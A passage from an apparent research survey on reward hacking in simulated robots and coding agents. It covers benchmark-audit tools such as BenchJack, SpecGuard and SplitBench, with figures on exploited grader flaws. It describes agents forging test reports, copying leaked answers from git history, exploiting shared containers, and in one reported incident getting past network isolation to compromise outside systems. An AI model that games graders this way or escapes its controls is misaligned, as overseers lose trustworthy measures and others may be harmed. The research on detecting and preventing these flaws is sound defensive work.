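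Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues built a tool for a similar purpose in *HybridFluctuat* (2009). They object that an analyser given only an input's range allows the input to jump instantly from its minimum to its maximum, which a temperature or a water level can't do. Their tool combines an analyser for C programs with a solver that computes guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. The user marks where the program reads a sensor or sends a command. At each mark, the solver advances the physical system to that moment and returns the range of possible readings.

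They tried it on three systems:

- **Two connected water tanks.** The tool proved that levels starting between 3 and 8 in one tank and 4 and 7 in the other stay between 2.4 and 8.5 and between 3.5 and 7.8. It divided the starting ranges into strips 0.1 wide, or about 1,500 combinations, and took an hour.
- **Heated rooms.** All rooms started at 20 degrees, with 10% uncertainty in quantities such as heater power and outside temperature. In 28 seconds the tool proved that no room falls to 11.5 degrees.
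- **A spacecraft.** The program was a simplified part of the control software for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, about 400 lines of C, with seven equations for the motion. The tool bounded the motion for the first 50 seconds, from a single starting state.

As Bouissou and colleagues acknowledge, the spacecraft result doesn't prove that the controller works indefinitely. A time limit is less of a problem for reward code, since most training runs have a fixed length. The restrictions to a single starting state and one particular controller are more serious. A designer who wants a bound before training has to allow for every command.

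The tool is also poorly suited to finding simulator exploits. Its solver encloses the exact solutions of the equations, as the Taylor-model tools in the verification competition do, so it would miss the 95 m/s bounce. Cousot's discretised code would include the bounce, but a simple interval analysis of that code can give bounds that grow at every step, as the boxes at the wall did.

A small model is most useful when most of the false alarms come from ignoring one physical fact. For the 5 cm cube, the model would need only the relation between the heights of its two faces and could leave out the arm. A run-time check could confirm with little computation that the simulator's output heights obey that relation.

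### The five methods compared

| Method | Hacks it can catch | Is a silent result a guarantee? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time invariant checks | Those that break a stated condition during a run | For the steps checked, if the proof is correct | A few comparisons per step, plus the proof |
| Alarm-directed search | Those that involve a flagged state the search can reach | No | At least one extra training run per alarm |
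| Replay with a smaller step or another engine | Those that depend on numerical details of one simulator | No | Twenty times the steps for the cart, or the work of rebuilding the task in a second engine |
| Penetration-free simulation | Prevents those that need objects to overlap or pass through each other | For overlap between covered objects only, if the collision test is correct | 7 to 144 times slower than real time for Li and colleagues' twisting rods |
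| Sound analysis with a physical model | Those that exceed a reward bound within the model | Yes, if the model allows everything the simulator can do | 28 seconds to an hour in Bouissou and colleagues' two smaller examples, plus the work of building the model |

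## Does the same division hold for language models trained in software environments?

A coding agent is a language model that runs commands, reads their output and edits files until it signals that its task is done. Laboratories train these agents much as they train simulated robots. The reward code is a grader, which often runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The environment is a container, a packaged operating system with its own files and processes and sometimes a network connection. A state is everything in the container at one moment, an action is a command, and the transition function is whatever the installed programs do in response. Benchmarks use the same arrangement to measure agents without training them, so most flaws in a benchmark's grader would also be flaws in a reward.

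### A grader within the agent's reach

The cart could change its velocity but not the code that returned it. A coding agent, however, often works in the same container where the grader later runs, so it may be able to write to the files the grader reads or to the grader itself.

Suppose a grader reads a report on 20 tests and returns 1 only if all 20 passed. If a program beyond the agent's control writes the report, the agent needs a solution that passes the tests to earn the reward. If the agent can write to the report, it can earn the reward without a solution by falsely recording that all 20 tests passed, even though the grader's code is still correct.

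The largest possible reward is 1 whether the analyst considers all states or only the reachable ones, so M_all equals M_reach. Neither number shows whether the grader can return 1 when the agent hasn't done the task. The analyst can't find this out by reading the grader alone, because a forged report of 20 passes looks the same as a genuine one.

Analysing reward code alone raised false alarms with simulators because physics rules out many inputs that the types allow, but a shared container rules out far fewer. For example, 20 pass/fail tests have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible reports, and an agent with write access can produce any of them, so an alarm about one of these inputs is likely to be true. An agent that can replace the grader causes a worse problem, a kind of weird state in which the code that runs is not the code the analyst read.

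Some closed-loop questions are easier to answer in software environments than in physics. Whether a robot's leg can reach a certain position depends on a long chain of calculations, but an analyst can usually tell whether an agent can write to a certain file by reading a short list of permissions and shared folders. The operating system enforces that list at every step, so the analyst doesn't have to follow any sequence of commands. The answer holds only if the operating system has no bug that lets the agent bypass the list.

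### 219 flaws in ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks. The auditing agent maps where the grader reads data that a tested agent controls, and it scans for eight classes of flaw. It then builds an exploit that runs through the benchmark's official entry point and scores as high as possible without solving any task.

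BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them and passed a third of the tasks on the tenth, AgentBench. The 219 flaws correspond to the alarms in earlier sections, and the ten working exploits to the witnesses. Wang and colleagues note that some flaws may not be exploitable on their own.

They also name one or two major flaws behind each exploit. This table counts them by class:

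| Group | Class of flaw | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | The grader executes text that the agent supplies | 2 |
| Scoring code | The agent's text can sway a language model acting as judge | 0 |
| Scoring code | Loose text matching | 1 |
| Scoring code | Gaps in the scoring logic | 1 |
| Shared or leaked state | The agent and grader share an environment | 4 |
| Shared or leaked state | The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
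| Shared or leaked state | The grader trusts reports that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excess permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need | 0 |

Shared or leaked state accounts for ten of the 14 entries and contributes to the exploits on eight of the ten benchmarks. The paper's appendix classifies most of the benchmarks somewhat differently, so the boundaries between classes are evidently loose, but the same eight involve shared or leaked state there too. Excess permissions mainly make other flaws worse.

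The full set of 219 flaws is split more evenly. Wang and colleagues find that the flaws are concentrated in four classes. Two are in scoring code, which may execute the agent's text or have gaps in its logic. The other two involve shared or leaked state, where the agent can reach the answers or the scorer trusts reports it shouldn't. Flaws from a shared environment are fewer, but a single one can expose every task in a benchmark.

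These counts don't show that environment faults cause 80% of reward hacks in software. The auditing agent was told to find one method that worked on as many tasks as possible, which favours flaws in the shared environment. A grader that relies on a report that can be altered could count as a reward fault or an environment fault, depending on the test applied. The study also doesn't show that agents use these exploits in ordinary runs, and some may be hard for a model to construct.

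### Checking the tests before any agent runs

BenchJack includes fixed rules that search code for known patterns. These rules can easily find a function that executes text, but Wang and colleagues say that such rules don't adequately cover logic errors. To recognise that a grader has skipped an important check, an analyst has to know what the task required. Benchmark designers can catch some of these errors with a simple test from Wang and colleagues' list, in which they run an agent that submits only empty answers and investigate every task on which it scores above zero.

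Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, take the missing information from the task description. They call a task conflicted if no program f can satisfy both the description D and the tests T:

there is no f for which Spec_D(f) and Test_T(f) are both true

For example, a description might specify a function that doubles a number, while the test passes only if the function returns 7 for an input of 3. An honest solution returns 6 and fails, so an agent earns more reward by cheating.

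SpecGuard uses a language model in three separate roles. In the first, the model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In the second, it translates the tests into Lean, and in the third, it connects the specification to the translated tests. Lean then checks a proof that the specification fails at least one test, without any coding agent attempting the task.

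Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software projects. They altered the tests to contradict the descriptions and compared SpecGuard with a language model that simply judged whether each task was conflicted. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Result | SpecGuard | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts proved in Lean | 51.1% | None |
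| Conflicts missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict on a conflicted task | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard detected 72.8% of the conflicts, though not always with a proof. Of 22 conflicts that had arisen naturally in public projects, it reported nine and proved eight of those.

The proofs are about the Lean translations, so a bad translation can make a valid proof misleading, as the false speed limit did to the proof about the cart. A manual audit found 52 of 60 certificates faithful to the original task. The method also covers only behaviour that can be expressed as inputs and outputs, so it excludes side effects such as changes to files.

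### Tests that accept wrong answers

A test suite may accept some wrong programs as well as the correct one. SpecGuard isn't designed to find this flaw, because the correct program satisfies both the tests and the description, so the two don't conflict.

Rajan looked for this weakness in June 2026 and expanded the audit in November. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 11 of the 49 SWE-bench tasks described earlier (22.4%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it in 28 or 29 in each of three runs (57.8% on average). The tests hadn't changed, so the rate depends on the attacking model as well as the tests. Both models had help that an ordinary agent wouldn't get, including some of the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%.

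Evidence from training data is more direct. Rajan examined a published set of 5,016 runs used to train a coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. He executed the patches from 873 of these runs and compared their behaviour with that of the correct fixes. In 169 cases (19.4%), the patch behaved differently from the correct fix on an input that the task described.

Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model judged 60 of the patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. One of them removed security checks from code that issues access tokens. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong, so both models judged 6.4% to be wrong and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person labelled any of the cases. The same procedure on a second training set, R2E-Gym, gave 5.4%.

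All of these are reward faults. The audit was designed to find weak tests, so its results don't show how common weak tests are compared with leaked answers or forged reports. But an analyst can find weak tests without knowing which files the agent could write to.

Terminal Wrench, a published collection of hacks, comes from an audit in which 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) were hackable, according to Rajan. The attackers worked from the task description alone (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*), so the lower rate doesn't mean that the tests were stronger.

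### Flaws that agents used

The attackers in these audits had instructions to cheat. Luo and colleagues instead examined 3,810 runs in which agents had passed ordinary benchmark tasks, covering 29 combinations of model and benchmark across five benchmarks.

They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect a real solution. For an unearned pass to count as a violation, evidence must also show how the agent got around the task, that it chose to do so, and that this affected its score or was meant to. Language models made these judgements. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

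The highest rates came from SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. They are shares of the tasks that each model passed and that qualified for the comparison, and a task counts if any passing attempt on it was a violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

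Most violations came through a few channels, especially git history (the record of a project's past versions), which sometimes contained the reference solution. Luo and colleagues also cite the software company Cursor's audit of 731 runs by one Claude model, which put looking up the answer in the original project at 57% and searching git history at 9%.

Leaked answers are a different flaw from forged reports. An agent that copies the reference solution submits a correct program, so even a perfect test suite would accept it. To find this flaw, an analyst has to examine what the agent could read as well as what it could write.

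The large drops in cheating rate between successive models don't mean that the benchmark became safer, because a leaked answer may remain reachable even if a particular model never uses it. Part of the drop comes from counting only passed tasks, since a model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it. But on the 36 tasks that both Claude models passed, the older model's rate was still 67%. Luo and colleagues also didn't give the models equal access to the network or git history, so the drop may not come only from a change in the models' behaviour.

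### Why patches often fail

After the first BenchJack audit, a second coding agent patched each benchmark. The original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack usually found new ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked at first | Tasks hacked after one round of patches | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Loose text matching |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Trusted reports and a gap in logic |
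| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Reachable answers |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Shared environment and trusted reports |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Shared environment and reachable answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Trusted reports |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Shared environment and excess permissions |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Shared environment and excess permissions |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Reachable answers and an open network |
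| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Shared environment |

Wang and colleagues conclude that patches held best when the data the grader read came from a different user, process or container than the agent's. This separation isn't always enough. MLE-bench's patch moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but the agent could still reconstruct them from public data.

Further patching brought the first four benchmarks in the table under 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld to zero. BenchJack found no more exploits in those two, though some may remain. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem when repairing tasks with leaked answers. Blocking the route used in a recorded run could leave the same information available by another route, so they also ran new attempts on the patched tasks.

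### Separating the grader from the agent

In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) propose separating the program that checks the results from the environment that runs the tests. In their framework, SplitBench, the agent works in one environment. SplitBench then copies the finished work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. A trusted program called the Oracle, which holds the expected answers, stays outside both environments. It sends the inputs and checks whether the outputs are correct.

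SplitBench assumes that the agent's code may take over the whole test environment. The code can return any output, but the Oracle doesn't use its reports of which tests passed. If there are 20 tests and each answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, a program that guesses at random has a 1 in 100²⁰ (10⁴⁰) chance of passing them all. With a single yes-or-no test, it would pass half the time.

The Oracle therefore has a much smaller set of possible inputs than an ordinary grader, because it receives only outputs of limited size and form, while an ordinary grader reads files and reports from a container that the agent controls. An analyst can assume that every permitted output is reachable and still get a useful result from the grader's code alone. Clipping the contact forces in the Ant robot's reward had a similar effect.

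The grader still has to handle those outputs carefully. In one early conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number that the agent's code reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the host computer's memory.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, at a median cost of about $10 each. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of the agents' attempts. This agreement is evidence that the conversion preserved ordinary grading, but not that the verdicts were correct, because weak tests can lead both graders to accept the same wrong answer.

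In a security test, agents that could read all the grading code but not the expected answers attacked the converted tasks. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests inherited from the original tasks, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. The converted tasks also rejected all 429 attacks written to test them. The original graders had accepted 230 of them. This result is weaker evidence because the conversions were required to reject those attacks.

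SplitBench depends on the expected answers and a random seed staying secret and on the containers staying isolated. It also can't fully prevent an agent from misusing a network service that the task allows. Houlamy and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that was meant to be isolated used such a service to get past its network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.
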